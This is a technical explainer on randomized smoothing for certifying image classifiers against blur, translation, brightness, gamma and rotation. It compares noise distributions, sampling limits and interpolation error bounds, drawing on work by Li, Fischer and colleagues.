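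Both formulas give a larger radius if the defender estimates pB separately instead of setting it to 1 − pA. With pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.03, the exponential radius rises from 1.61 to 2.04 times the mean. According to *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), a radius based on both probabilities can certify images with pA below one half, which is most useful with wide noise. However, the defender must then split the permitted error among several estimates.

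### Five distributions at equal variance

Li and colleagues derive radii for three more distributions. The table lists the radii from all five formulas with pB = 1 − pA and a standard deviation of 1. Folded Gaussian noise is the absolute value of a Gaussian variable.

| Noise | Radius | pA = 0.6 | pA = 0.9 | pA = 0.99 | pA = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Φ⁻¹(pA) | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
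| Laplace | −ln(2 − 2pA)/√2 | 0.16 | 1.14 | 2.77 | 4.39 |
| Uniform | 2√3 · (pA − ½) | 0.35 | 1.39 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Folded Gaussian | 1.66 · (Φ⁻¹((1 + pA)/2) − 0.674) | 0.28 | 1.61 | 3.15 | 4.34 |
| Exponential | −ln(2 − 2pA) | 0.22 | 1.61 | 3.91 | 6.21 |

Exponential noise gives the largest radius only when pA exceeds about 0.9. Below that, uniform or folded Gaussian noise gives a larger one. The radius for uniform noise can't exceed half the width of its interval, because a shift that large moves half of the probability outside the original interval. The other radii grow without bound as pA approaches 1, and the exponential one grows fastest.

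The Laplace distribution is an exponential distribution mirrored around zero. Both give the same formula for the certified radius in terms of the scale parameter, but at equal scale the Laplace distribution has twice the variance, so at equal variance its radius is smaller by a factor of √2. The radius is smaller because Laplace noise guards against shifts in both directions, which a defender against blur doesn't need because blur can only increase.

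### The comparison on blur

The equal-variance comparison assumes, as Li and colleagues state, that the smoothed classifier has the same pA under every distribution with the same variance. We have no reason to expect this to hold exactly. At a standard deviation of 10, the average squared blur radius is 10 for exponential noise, 13.2 for folded Gaussian noise and 17.3 for uniform noise. Exponential noise therefore usually blurs images less, which should help the classifier. But 0.25% of its squared radii exceed 60, compared with 0.03% for folded Gaussian noise and none for uniform noise. These rare, very blurred copies matter when a certificate requires a pA close to 1.

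An experiment can show which distribution gives the largest certified radius, because it measures pA instead of assuming it. Li and colleagues smoothed classifiers with each of the three one-sided distributions and kept all other training and certification settings the same. They set the standard deviation of the noise to 10 on ImageNet and MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) and to 5 on CIFAR-10. Exponential noise gave the largest average certified radius on all three datasets.

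Part of that result was certain in advance, because uniform noise with a standard deviation of 10 covers squared radii from 0 to 34.6 and cannot certify anything beyond 17.3, however good the classifier is. Certifying up to 36, the range used on ImageNet, would require uniform noise over an interval wider than 72, with an average squared radius above 36. Folded Gaussian noise can certify up to 36, but it needs a pA of about 0.996, compared with 0.986 for exponential noise.

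### Wider and narrower noise

After choosing a family of distributions, the defender must choose its width. Li and colleagues trained and certified ImageNet classifiers at three widths for each transformation. The table lists their accuracies, along with the required pA and maximum range calculated from the formulas above.

| Transformation and range | Noise | pA must exceed | Maximum range with 100,000 samples | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
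|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, squared radius up to 36 | mean 5 | 0.9996 | 44 | 0.0% | 63.4% |
| | mean 10 | 0.986 | 89 | 51.6% | 59.2% |
| | mean 20 | 0.917 | 178 | 48.4% | 53.2% |
| Translation, up to 100 pixels | σ = 20 | 0.9999997 | 76 | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| | σ = 30 | 0.9996 | 114 | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| | σ = 40 | 0.994 | 152 | 55.4% | 70.0% |
| Brightness, ±0.4 | σ = 0.3 | 0.909 | 1.1 | 70.2% | 73.2% |
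| | σ = 0.4 | 0.841 | 1.5 | 70.0% | 72.2% |
| | σ = 0.5 | 0.788 | 1.9 | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Li and colleagues observe that certified accuracy usually rises with the width of the noise and then falls. Wider noise lowers the pA that a certificate requires, but it also reduces clean accuracy, which is the upper limit on certified accuracy. For brightness, all three pA thresholds are easy to meet, so certified accuracy stays within about three points of clean accuracy and falls with it from the narrowest width onward.

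### The sampling ceiling

Even a perfect classifier would score zero for translation at σ = 20, because a finite sample limits the radius. When all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on pA is 0.001^(1/n), or 0.99993 for 100,000 copies. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.81, the radius cannot exceed 3.81 × 20 ≈ 76 pixels, so every image fails at 100 pixels. The same limit applies to pixel noise, and it makes certified accuracy drop abruptly to zero in the plots of Cohen and colleagues.

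A million copies would raise the ceiling only to 87 pixels, and ten million to 97. Reaching 100 pixels would take about 24 million copies, all classified with the same label. Li and colleagues needed 162 seconds per image to certify translation with 100,000 copies, so at that rate 24 million would take about eleven hours per image. Raising the allowed error rate from 0.1% to 1% adds only two pixels. Doubling σ doubles the ceiling without requiring more copies.

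At σ = 30, the ceiling is 114 pixels, so certified accuracy would be zero at 115. Yet it hardly falls as the range approaches the ceiling. Li and colleagues report 50.0% at 100 pixels, 49.4% at 105 and 46.8% at 110. An image can be certified for 110 pixels only if at most two of its 100,000 copies receive a different label, so the vote was practically unanimous for almost half of the images.

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues certified no images against contrast changes of ±40% with σ = 0.2, but 82.4% of them with σ = 0.3. At σ = 0.2, the two-step bound for contrast requires a pA above 0.99999, which 100,000 samples cannot establish.

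Blur noise with a mean of 5 certified no ImageNet images, even though its ceiling, a squared radius of 44, is above the required 36. On MNIST, the same noise certified 90.4% of images over the same range. The certificate allows up to 19 disagreements in 100,000 copies, and apparently no ImageNet image in the test stayed within that limit. A likely reason is that only about 75 in 100,000 draws exceed 36, so training included almost no blur that strong. Still, exactly zero is surprising for a network that classifies 63.4% of clean images correctly. With only 10,000 copies, the ceiling would have been 33 and no image could have been certified over the full range, but the paper gives 100,000 as the number for all transformations of this kind.

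Other work tries to use samples more efficiently. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) fixes the permitted rates of false and missed certificates and lets the number of samples vary. The usual confidence bound assumes a sample size set in advance, so this approach requires different statistical methods. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares without sampling. It then calibrates the predictions once on held-out data to obtain radii that hold with high probability.

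### Bounding the slope of the vote share

General Lipschitz, the method of Korzh and colleagues, certifies a classifier by bounding how fast the vote share h of the correct class can fall as the attacker's parameter moves away from zero, rather than by comparing two distributions.

For Gaussian noise, the steepest possible slope at a vote share of h is the standard normal density at Φ⁻¹(h), divided by σ. This is 0.40/σ when h is one half but only 0.027/σ when h is 0.99. Using the largest slope everywhere would be valid, but would give a radius of only 1.23σ when pA = 0.99. Korzh and colleagues instead divide the slope of h by its bound at the current h and integrate along the path. For Gaussian noise, the integral is σΦ⁻¹(h), which can fall by at most one unit for each unit of attack. It starts at σΦ⁻¹(pA) and reaches zero when h reaches one half, so the radius is σΦ⁻¹(pA), the same as before,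 or 2.33σ in the example.

The method is more useful when there is no convenient formula, as when brightness and contrast change together. Korzh and colleagues then estimate the slope bound numerically. At each point on a grid of attack parameters, they draw random samples, calculate how quickly each sample's log-density changes in the direction of the attack, and sort the samples by that rate. The worst classifier assigns its label to the samples at the top of the list until it reaches the given vote share. Korzh and colleagues do this calculation once for each network and transformation. Certifying an image then requires only its vote share, which they estimate from 1,000 copies.

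For brightness and contrast changes of up to 40% on ImageNet, they report a certified accuracy of 62%, against 59% for TSS. A gain is plausible because the slope bound avoids the loose two-step argument of TSS. Their larger gains are harder to explain. For shifts of up to 56 pixels along each axis, they report 49%, against 28% for TSS, although both methods use the same formula for additive parameters with Gaussian noise. The gap must come from training, sampling or some other part of the setup. In their own tests of TSS, Li and colleagues certified 50% over a larger range.

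Adding brightness changes of ±0.2 to these shifts gives 46% against 2%. If the range includes shifts of 56 pixels along both axes at once, the stated noise requires a pA above 0.996, but 1,000 copies can establish at most 0.992. Since the Gaussian bound is tight, either the range is smaller than it appears or the numerical bound is too generous. Korzh and colleagues acknowledge that their numerical scheme introduces errors. They show that its results stabilize as the number of samples grows, but this is weaker evidence than a proven limit on the error.

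### Parameters that multiply

Gamma correction raises every pixel value between 0 and 1 to a power γ, which darkens the image if γ is above 1 and brightens it if γ is below 1. Applying γ and then β gives the power γβ, so the parameters multiply. Fischer and colleagues took logarithms to make them additive. Gaussian noise on ln γ then certifies a range that is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so any certificate that covers γ = 2 also covers γ = ½.

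Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, smooth over γ directly with a Rayleigh distribution. It produces only positive values, and they set its median to 1, which stands for an unchanged image. The probability of a draw below z is then F(z) = 1 − 2^(−z²). Against an attack that increases γ, the worst classifier returns A below the point t where F(t) = pA. The attack multiplies every draw by γ and leaves A with a probability of F(t/γ), which falls to one half when γ = t. The same argument applies to smaller γ, so the certificate covers

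√(−log₂ pA) < γ < √(−log₂(1 − pA)).

For pA = 0.9, the certified range runs from 0.39 to 1.82, the 10th and 90th percentiles of the noise. The range is lopsided, since it covers division by more than 2.5 but not doubling.

On CIFAR-10, Rayleigh noise certified more images than Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise on ln γ for small values of γ, but not across the whole range. Muravev and Petiushko also tested robustness in practice and found that a network trained on gamma-corrected images was almost as robust without smoothing as with it. Smoothing made the proof possible but slowed prediction.

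They also stopped assuming that gamma correction composes exactly. To cover 8-bit rounding errors, they added pixel noise inside the gamma smoothing, so every random γ required its own batch of noisy copies. Certified accuracy fell considerably. The error bound covered only 90% of cases, so the guarantee applies to images on average and not to each one.

### Noise restricted to allowed values

Another way to respect a constraint is to draw ordinary Gaussian noise and discard any values that are not allowed. In this case, pA is the share of kept draws classified as A. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that the usual radius remains valid when the allowed set is convex and does not change as the attack moves the centre of the noise.

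The formula can fail with other sets. In one of their examples, the filter keeps only values below −1 or above 1, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19 even though the prediction changes at a distance of 0.1. They also show that no formula based only on shares among the kept draws can guarantee a positive radius for every filter. The remedy is to count the discarded draws in the total and use the share of all draws that are both kept and labelled A. This gives a valid radius, which is exactly 0.1 in the example above.

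Blur does not meet the condition, even though the non-negative numbers form a convex set. The defender adds a non-negative blur to an image that already has blur α, so the total is at least α and the allowed set shifts with the attack. This changes the certified radius for folded Gaussian noise, which is Gaussian noise with the negative draws discarded. At pA = 0.99 the correct radius is 1.90σ, while the ordinary Gaussian formula would give 2.33σ, which is too large for a valid certificate.

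## Why rotating twice differs from rotating once

Turning a sheet of paper by 15° twice has the same effect as turning it once by 30°. A digital image behaves differently because it has values only at fixed pixel positions, and most pixels land between those positions after a turn. The computer must then estimate new values on the grid. Each further rotation bases its estimates on the previous ones, so the errors build up.

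### How a computer rotates an image

Software rotates an image by working backwards from the output. For each output pixel, it calculates which point of the input would land there and reads the input at that point. Working forwards would leave holes wherever no input pixel happens to land. If (r, s) is the position of an output pixel measured from the centre of the image, a counterclockwise rotation by θ takes its value from the point

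u = r cos θ + s sin θ, v = −r sin θ + s cos θ.

This point usually lies between four input pixels, so the software has to interpolate. *Certified geometric robustness* (2026), which describes rotation, translation, shearing and scaling in this way, uses bilinear interpolation as the most common choice. Let i and j be u and v rounded down to whole numbers, and let a = u − i and b = v − j be the remainders. The new pixel value is then

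(1 − a)(1 − b) · x[i, j] + a(1 − b) · x[i + 1, j] + (1 − a)b · x[i, j + 1] + ab · x[i + 1, j + 1].

The four weights sum to one, and the closest pixel gets the largest weight. For a 30° rotation, the output pixel at (9, 5) takes its value from the point (10.29, −0.17). That value combines 59% of input pixel (10, 0), 24% of (11, 0), 12% of (10, −1) and 5% of (11, −1).

Averaging can destroy information. Suppose a long row of pixels alternates between black and white, and the software shifts it by half a pixel. Each new pixel is the average of a black pixel and a white one, so the whole row turns an even grey. The same row with black and white swapped gives the same grey, so the original row can't be recovered from the result.

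### Two half steps and one whole step

The smallest example of the composition problem is a single white pixel in a black row, (0, 1, 0), with more black pixels on either side. Shifting the row by half a pixel with linear interpolation, the one-dimensional version of the formula above, spreads the white over two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.5. A second shift by half a pixel gives 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. A single shift by a whole pixel needs no interpolation and gives 0, 1 and 0 at the same three positions. The ℓ2 distance between the two results is

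√(0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.61.

Rotation does the same thing in two dimensions. If a black image has one white pixel ten pixels to the right of the centre, a single rotation by 30° spreads the white over three pixels, the brightest with a value of 0.59. Two rotations by 15° spread it over ten pixels, the brightest with a value of 0.33. The ℓ2 distance between the two resulting images is 0.33, and in a photograph tens of thousands of pixels contribute to the total. Li and colleagues show a photograph rotated in one step and in two, and the two versions look very similar even though their pixel values differ.

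### The step of the proof that fails

The proof for additive transformations fails at its first step, which replaces the attacker's angle α and the defender's random angle ε with their sum. For the base classifier h and class A, that step is

P(h(φ(φ(x, α), ε)) = A) = P(h(φ(x, α + ε)) = A).

This equation is false for rotation with interpolation because the classifier receives different images on the two sides. The proof after this step concerns only the distributions of ε and α + ε and remains correct.

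The failure leaves the certificate unsupported, because in general no single rotation of x produces the twice-rotated images that the base classifier h receives after an attack. h could label every once-rotated image correctly and every twice-rotated one incorrectly. The defender would then measure a pA close to 1 and certify a large range of angles, even though the attack would succeed every time.

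The problem also occurs in real networks, though they behave less extremely. Fischer and colleagues calculated the usual radius, ignoring interpolation, for 30 images from each of several datasets, then rotated each image by random angles within its radius. The smoothed classifier changed its answer for 14 of the 30 CIFAR-10 images, one ImageNet image and none of the MNIST digits. Each radius holds only with a stated confidence, so chance could explain the one ImageNet failure but not the 14 on CIFAR-10.

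In a further test, Fischer and colleagues blackened everything outside a central circle, retrained the networks and still found violations for 10 CIFAR-10 images. They then replaced each pair of successive rotations with a single rotation by the sum of the angles, which they could do because the attacker's angle is known in an experiment. All the violations disappeared, which showed that rotating twice had caused them.

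The failure of composition also affects a defender who has only the attacked image. With pixel noise, if x′ = x + δ, then x = x′ − δ, so a certificate for x′ that covers changes of length ‖δ‖ also covers x and shows that the attack did not change the answer. With rotation, turning x′ back by the attacker's angle gives a blurred copy of x. In the one-dimensional example, shifting the row half a pixel to the right and then half a pixel to the left gives 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 instead of 0, 1 and 0. The original x is therefore usually not a rotation of x′, so proving that the classifier gives the same answer for every rotation of x′ does not show that it gives that answer for x.

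### Sharp edges and resolution

Linear interpolation leaves a smooth gradient almost unchanged and blurs fine detail the most. If the brightness along a row of pixels is a wave with a wavelength of w pixels, a half-pixel shift multiplies the wave's height by cos(π/w), and two such shifts multiply it by cos²(π/w). After two shifts, a wave with a wavelength of 20 pixels loses 2.4% of its height, one with a wavelength of 4 loses half, and the alternating black and white row, with a wavelength of 2, loses all of it. A whole-pixel shift loses no detail, but a rotation moves different parts of the image by different fractions of a pixel, so most of the image loses some.

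Fischer and colleagues reduce the composition error by blurring both images before comparing them. The error is mostly fine detail, so a Gaussian blur removes most of it while leaving the larger shapes that the classifier relies on.

Higher resolution can increase or reduce the error from transforming an image twice instead of once, depending on what the extra pixels show. Across a sharp edge between black and white, two half-pixel shifts differ from one whole-pixel shift by 0.25 in each of the two pixels at the edge. For an edge 100 pixels long, the total ℓ2 distance is about 3.5 in each colour channel. If doubling the resolution leaves the edge equally sharp, the edge becomes 200 pixels long and the error grows by a factor of √2. In a smooth scene, doubling the resolution spreads each transition over twice as many pixels and roughly halves the total error, even though there are four times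 as many pixels. Comparing datasets does not show which effect is larger, because their images differ in content as well as size.

Scaling has the same problem. Muravev and Petiushko resized CIFAR-10 images and then returned them to their original size, which made them look less sharp. They found the resulting error too large to cover with Gaussian pixel noise while keeping accuracy satisfactory. They note that shrinking is harder to handle than enlarging, since enlarging is in theory reversible. An image shrunk to half its width and height has only a quarter as many pixels, so it cannot hold all the detail of the original.

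### Corners and padding

Rotating a square image pushes its corners out of the frame and leaves areas with no data, which Fischer and colleagues fill with black. Two rotations by 15° therefore cut off different parts of the picture than one rotation by 30°, and the black pixels can be entirely different in colour from what should be there.

Blackening everything outside the largest central circle solves most of this problem, because a rotation maps the circle onto itself. Fischer and colleagues and Li and colleagues both do this, which blackens about 21% of the area of a square image. The table shows the largest composition errors that Fischer and colleagues observed for rotation, with and without the mask and the blur.

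| Dataset | Mask and blur | Mask only | Blur only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.36 | 2.47 | 0.36 | 2.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.51 | 2.66 | 6.08 | 18.17 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 9.25 | 70.66 | 75.69 |

The corners account for most of the error on ImageNet. On MNIST, the mask makes almost no difference because the corners are already black, and nearly all the error comes from the sharp edges of the digits. Pixel-noise certificates on ImageNet reach radii of about 1, so only using the mask and blur together brings the error within their range. These are the largest errors in a sample of images and angles, and other images may have larger ones.

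### Other interpolation methods and rounding

Nearest-neighbour interpolation avoids averaging by copying the closest input pixel, but it still does not compose, for the same reason as rounded translations. On the row (0, 1, 0), two shifts of 0.4 pixels and one shift of 0.8 give results that are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, more than twice the 0.61 of the linear example. The method does make certification easier in one way, because a range of angles produces only finitely many different images and a defender can check them all. This is slow for large images. Fischer and colleagues cite an earlier method that took 714 seconds per ImageNet image to cover rotations of ±2°.

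Bicubic interpolation uses 16 neighbours instead of four and gives some of them negative weights, which preserves edges better. For a half-pixel shift in one dimension, a common version uses the weights −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. Shifting the row (0, 1, 0) twice with these weights gives a composition error of 0.51, slightly less than with linear interpolation.

On real images, Fischer and colleagues needed larger error bounds for bicubic interpolation than for bilinear, so a sharper interpolation method does not automatically make certification easier. The bound needed to cover 99% of ImageNet images was 2.50 for bicubic and 1.35 for bilinear. On CIFAR-10, the bound rose from 0.55 to 1.10. They do not explain the increase. Part of it may come from how they calculate bounds on small images. They track the lowest and highest possible value of each pixel, which tends to exaggerate errors when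 weights have different signs.

Even with perfect interpolation, rotations would not compose exactly if the attacker saves the rotated image in an ordinary 8-bit file, because saving it rounds the pixel values. Fischer and colleagues include this rounding in their error estimates. Their blur also reduces rounding errors, which vary almost randomly from pixel to pixel and largely cancel when averaged. The filter they use on ImageNet reduces such random errors to about a fifth.

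### Two errors with the same name

Fischer and colleagues and Li and colleagues both write about bounding the "interpolation error", but they mean different quantities. Fischer and colleagues mean the composition error, the difference between rotating twice and rotating once:

‖φ(φ(x, α), β) − φ(x, α + β)‖₂.

Li and colleagues start from a list of sampled angles α₁, …, α_N within the attacker's range S. Their quantity is the nearest-sample distance, the largest distance from any rotated image in the range to the closest sampled one:

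M_S = max over α in S of min over i of ‖φ(x, α) − φ(x, αᵢ)‖₂.

Here, each image has been rotated only once. Both quantities depend on the image and the interpolation method but not on the classifier, so a defender can calculate them without running it.

Perfect resampling would eliminate the composition error but not the nearest-sample distance, because an image rotated by 10° differs from the same image rotated by 10.1° however accurately both are computed. For the row (0, 1, 0), suppose the samples are shifts of zero and one pixel, and the attacker shifts by half a pixel. With linear interpolation, the attacker's row contains 0.5 and 0.5, which is about 0.71 from either sample. Perfect resampling, which in signal theory uses a weighted average over the whole infinite row, would raise the distance to about 0.85. Linear interpolation gives a smaller distance only because it blurs the white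 pixel.

Adding the half-pixel shift to the samples reduces the nearest-sample distance from 0.71 to 0.35, and sampling more finely can reduce it as far as the defender likes. But the composition error of two half-pixel shifts stays at 0.61 however many shifts the defender samples. Reducing that error requires changing the images or the interpolation, as the mask and blur do.

The quantity a defender must bound depends on how they smooth the classifier. Fischer and colleagues smooth over angles, so their classifier rotates an image that the attacker has already rotated, and they must bound the composition error. Li and colleagues smooth with pixel noise and compare the attacked image with sampled rotations of the original. Their classifier never rotates the attacked image, so they need to bound only the nearest-sample distance.

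## Smoothing over angles and paying for the composition error

After masking and blurring, a twice-rotated image differs by only a small pixel distance from the once-rotated image that the proof assumes. Fischer and colleagues therefore keep the random angles and also make the classifier robust to pixel changes of that size. The proof holds again if both images are guaranteed to get the same label.

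### Two layers of noise

The inner layer, h_E, is the base classifier h smoothed with Gaussian pixel noise, so each of its predictions comes with a certified ℓ2 radius. The outer layer draws angles from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, rotates the image by each angle, runs h_E on every rotated copy and takes a majority vote.

Suppose the composition error for the image x is at most E. We call an angle safe if h_E classifies x rotated by that angle as A with a certified radius of at least E. Angles at which h_E abstains or has a certified radius below E count against A.

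Let pA be the share of random angles β that are safe. If the attacker first rotates the image by α, the total angle is α + β, which follows the same Gaussian distribution shifted by α. By the usual argument, at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − |α|/σ) of the total angles are still safe, which is more than half as long as |α| is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). The classifier receives the twice-rotated image, which lies within E of x rotated once by the total angle, so h_E returns A on it at every safe angle, and A wins the vote.

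It is hard to compute a useful E that holds for every random angle. Fischer and colleagues use one that holds with probability at least 1 − ρ, and assume that h_E may return anything in the remaining cases. At worst, those cases have raised the measured share of A by ρ and lowered that of its closest rival by ρ. The certified radius is therefore

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA − ρ) − Φ⁻¹(pB + ρ)).

With σ = 30° and pB = 1 − pA, this simplifies to 30° · Φ⁻¹(pA − ρ). The certificate covers 30° once pA − ρ exceeds Φ(1) ≈ 0.841, so if ρ is 0.001, about 84.2% of the angles must be safe.

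In the inner layer, each safe angle needs its own large majority of noisy copies with the same label. For MNIST, Fischer and colleagues use E = 0.45 and pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, so this majority must exceed 96.4% for the inner radius to reach 0.45.

The sample sizes of the two layers multiply, so certifying one MNIST digit with 200 angles and 10,000 noisy copies for each takes two million runs of the network. On larger images Fischer and colleagues save time by sampling only 50 angles, but then a much smaller share of them can be unsafe. At their confidence level, a certificate for 30° allows 18 unsafe angles out of 200 but only one out of 50. Even if every angle is safe, the radius cannot exceed about 57° with 200 angles or 37° with 50.

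### Guarantees for test images and for received images

Fischer and colleagues distinguish two guarantees a certified defence can give. A distributional guarantee comes from certifying test images whose originals the defender has. If 85% of them are classified correctly and certified for rotations of up to 30°, then about 85% of new images from the same source should also keep their correct label under any such rotation. An individual guarantee applies to a single image that arrives while the system is in use, possibly already rotated by an attacker. Under this guarantee, the image gets the same label as its original, which the defender has never seen.

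For added noise, one calculation provides both guarantees, because a certificate computed around the received image x′ also covers the original x. One calculation isn't enough for rotation, because rotating x′ usually can't reproduce x exactly.

To connect x′ with x, the defender needs an upper bound on the distance between each rotated copy φ(x′, β) and the single rotation φ(x, α + β). If that distance is at most E, the proof above also works in reverse. The safe angles found by rotating x′ correspond to total angles for x, and shifting their distribution back by α shows that A wins the vote on x too. But the defender knows only x′, not x or α.

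The three versions of smoothing over parameterized transformations (SPT) differ in how they deal with E. BaseSPT ignores the composition error, DistSPT estimates a bound from images whose originals are available, and IndivSPT calculates one from the received image alone. According to Fischer and colleagues, the TSS method of Li and colleagues has to start from an unaltered image, so it can provide a distributional guarantee but not an individual one.

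### BaseSPT: a vote without a certificate

BaseSPT leaves out the inner layer. It rotates the received image by 1,000 random angles, runs an ordinary network on each copy and returns the most common label. For CIFAR-10 this takes about a second per image and requires no special training.

Fischer and colleagues tested BaseSPT on three attacked versions of each of 1,000 images. To make each version, they tried 100 random rotations of the image and kept the one that gave the network the highest error. With rotations of up to 30°, the unsmoothed network classified 26% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, and BaseSPT raised this to 85%. On GTSRB, a set of traffic sign photographs, accuracy rose from 30% to 88%. BaseSPT was less effective against shifts of up to four pixels on MNIST, where it raised accuracy from 3% to 53%.

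These results are empirical, and the attack was fairly weak. It chose rotations that fooled the unsmoothed network, and other rotations might be more effective against the vote. The radius formula offers no guarantee here either. As with rotations, Fischer and colleagues found shifts that broke the supposed certificates of 14 out of 30 CIFAR-10 images.

### DistSPT: one error bound for a whole dataset

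The simplest way to find E is to measure the composition error on many images and choose a value at least as large as nearly all the measured errors. For a given image and random angle β, the defender needs the largest error over every angle α the attacker might use. Trying many values of α would give only a lower bound on that maximum, so Fischer and colleagues use interval analysis, which gives an upper bound.

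Interval analysis replaces the single angle α with a range of angles and calculates the lowest and highest value each pixel can take over that range. It then carries these limits through the second rotation, the subtraction and the norm. The resulting upper bound is always valid but often too large, because the calculation ignores how the pixels depend on one another. Suppose an attacker shifts the row (0, 1, 0) by t pixels, where t is between 0 and 1. The white pixel then spreads over two positions, with values 1 − t and t. These values always add up to 1, but interval analysis only limits each one to between 0 and 1, so it includes the impossible case where both are 1. Its upper bound on the row's norm is therefore √2 ≈ 1.41, while the true maximum is 1.

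Splitting the range into smaller pieces and taking the worst result among them tightens the bound. With ten equal pieces, the bound in this example falls to 1.005. Rotation also needs fine splitting because the composition error is the difference between two images that depend on the same α, but the intervals allow a different α in each.

Fischer and colleagues calculated such bounds for 1,000 images and set E slightly above the largest, at 0.45 for MNIST and 0.55 for CIFAR-10. They then tested these values on 1,000 images with 8,000 random angles each. An image passed if they could show that its error stayed within E for at least 99.9% of possible angles. Showing this with 99.9% confidence takes about 6,900 random angles, even if the error stays within E for all of them. They concluded that at least 99% of images from each dataset meet the condition.

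An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Fischer and colleagues said that a guarantee over an entire, unknown data distribution seems laborious to compute, but still found the measure informative. The test covers only images from the same source as the sample, so images from another camera, or with sharper edges, could have larger errors.

In a variant, Fischer and colleagues calculate a separate E for each test image. These bounds averaged 0.34 on both datasets, so the inner layer needs less noise. They also check each bound with far fewer random angles, only 400. Even if none of these exceeds the bound, the defender can only conclude that at most about 1.7% of all angles do, so ρ is larger than with a bound for the whole dataset. In practice, the benefit of a smaller E usually outweighs the larger ρ.

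The table shows certified accuracy for rotations. The figures come from the corrected paper that Fischer and colleagues posted on arXiv in 2021, after finding an implementation bug that had affected the results published at the NeurIPS conference.

| Dataset | Error bound E | Angles sampled | Certified at 0° | Certified at 10° | Certified at 30° | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.45 for all images | 200 | 89% | 88% | 85% | 22 s |
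| MNIST | per image, 0.34 on average | 200 | 93% | 92% | 90% | 74 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 for all images | 50 | 31% | 28% | 19% | 90 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 for all images | 200 | 32% | 30% | 25% | 351 s |
| CIFAR-10 | per image, 0.34 on average | 50 | 35% | 30% | 22% | 174 s |

Raising the number of angles from 50 to 200 hardly changes the CIFAR-10 result at 0°, but adds six points at 30°. One would expect this if many images have a few unsafe angles, because a certificate for 30° allows only one unsafe angle in 50. On MNIST the vote was usually unanimous, and the median certified radius with the dataset-wide bound was 57.2°, the maximum possible with 200 angles.

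Rotation accounts for only a small part of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10. The ordinary network used for BaseSPT classifies 91% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 56% for the network that Fischer and colleagues trained to withstand rotation and pixel noise, for use with the dataset-wide bound. Adding the two layers of smoothing reduces this to 32% at 0°, and extending the range to 30° lowers it by another seven points. Fischer and colleagues identify the network's robustness to pixel noise as the main limit, so better pixel-noise certificates would directly improve their own. The per-image bounds let them train a network with less noise. It had a clean accuracy of 70%, though the final certified accuracies were little different.

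In the conference paper, Fischer and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 97% on MNIST and 56% on CIFAR-10 with 200 angles. After they corrected the bug, the figures at 0° were 89% and 32%. The bug may not explain the whole drop, because they also used different error bounds and sample sizes in the new experiments. They credit Maurice Weber and Linyi Li, who co-wrote TSS, with pointing out the bug.

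Translation was harder to certify than rotation. For MNIST shifts of up to two pixels along each axis, the dataset-wide bound was 0.65. Certified accuracy was 64% at a distance of zero and 49% at √2 pixels, or one pixel along each axis. With per-image bounds, Fischer and colleagues certified 82% of the digits at a distance of two pixels. That certificate does not cover the corners of the attacker's range, because a shift of two pixels along both axes has a length of 2.8 pixels.

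A dataset-wide bound also lets a defender certify received images, since the bound doesn't require the original. In a test on 100 MNIST digits rotated by an attacker within 30°, DistSPT classified 91 correctly and certified that their labels matched those of the originals. Each certificate assumes that the unseen original is among the 99% of images that E covers. An attacker who can choose which image to rotate may look for one in the other 1%.

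### IndivSPT: bounding every possible original

IndivSPT removes this assumption by working out which originals could have produced the received image. The defender knows the interpolation method and the range of angles available to the attacker. Each received pixel is a weighted average of up to four original pixels, so its value limits the values those pixels could have had.

Fischer and colleagues illustrate this with a single pixel. They place the pixels at odd coordinates, two units apart, with the image centred at (0, 0). The attacker has rotated the image clockwise by an unknown angle between 23° and 26°. The received pixel at (5, 1) has a value of about 0.9, and the task is to use it to find the possible values of the original pixel at (3, 3).

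Turning the point (5, 1) back by 23° to 26° puts it in a small box that runs from 4.06 to 4.21 horizontally and 2.85 to 3.11 vertically. The true path is a thin arc, so most combinations of angle and position in the box are impossible, but the box is easier to handle. The box crosses the line at height 3, so the received value may come from the four original pixels at the corners of the square above that line or from those at the corners of the square below it. The pixel at (3, 3) is a corner of both.

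In the upper square, the pixel at (3, 3) has the least influence when the source point is as far from it as possible, at (4.21, 3.11). Its weight there is about 0.37, and the other three pixels share the remaining 0.63. Even if all three were white, they would contribute only 0.63 of the received 0.9, so the pixel at (3, 3) must have contributed at least 0.27. Its value was therefore at least 0.27/0.37 ≈ 0.73. Setting the other three to black gives an upper limit above 2, which is no help because pixel values cannot exceed 1.

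The same calculation for the lower square gives a minimum of 0.72. The defender does not know which square is correct, so they have to keep the weaker limit. Other received pixels provide further limits, and combining them all leaves a range of 0.73 to 1 for the pixel at (3, 3).

Repeating this for every pixel gives the lowest and highest value each pixel could have had in the original image. A second round can then use these ranges for the neighbouring pixels instead of assuming anything from 0 to 1, which narrows the ranges further. Fischer and colleagues run ten rounds. Most of the improvement comes from the first few, but additional rounds take almost no time.

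They also split the attacker's range of angles into pieces and reconstruct the original separately for each. Sometimes the limits on a pixel conflict, such as when one received pixel requires a value above 0.8 and another a value below 0.5. Then no original can have produced the received image at those angles, so the defender can discard that piece. For the remaining pieces, interval analysis bounds the distance between φ(x′, β) and φ(x, α + β) over all possible originals x and angles α. The reconstruction does not depend on β, so the defender computes it once and reuses it for every random angle.

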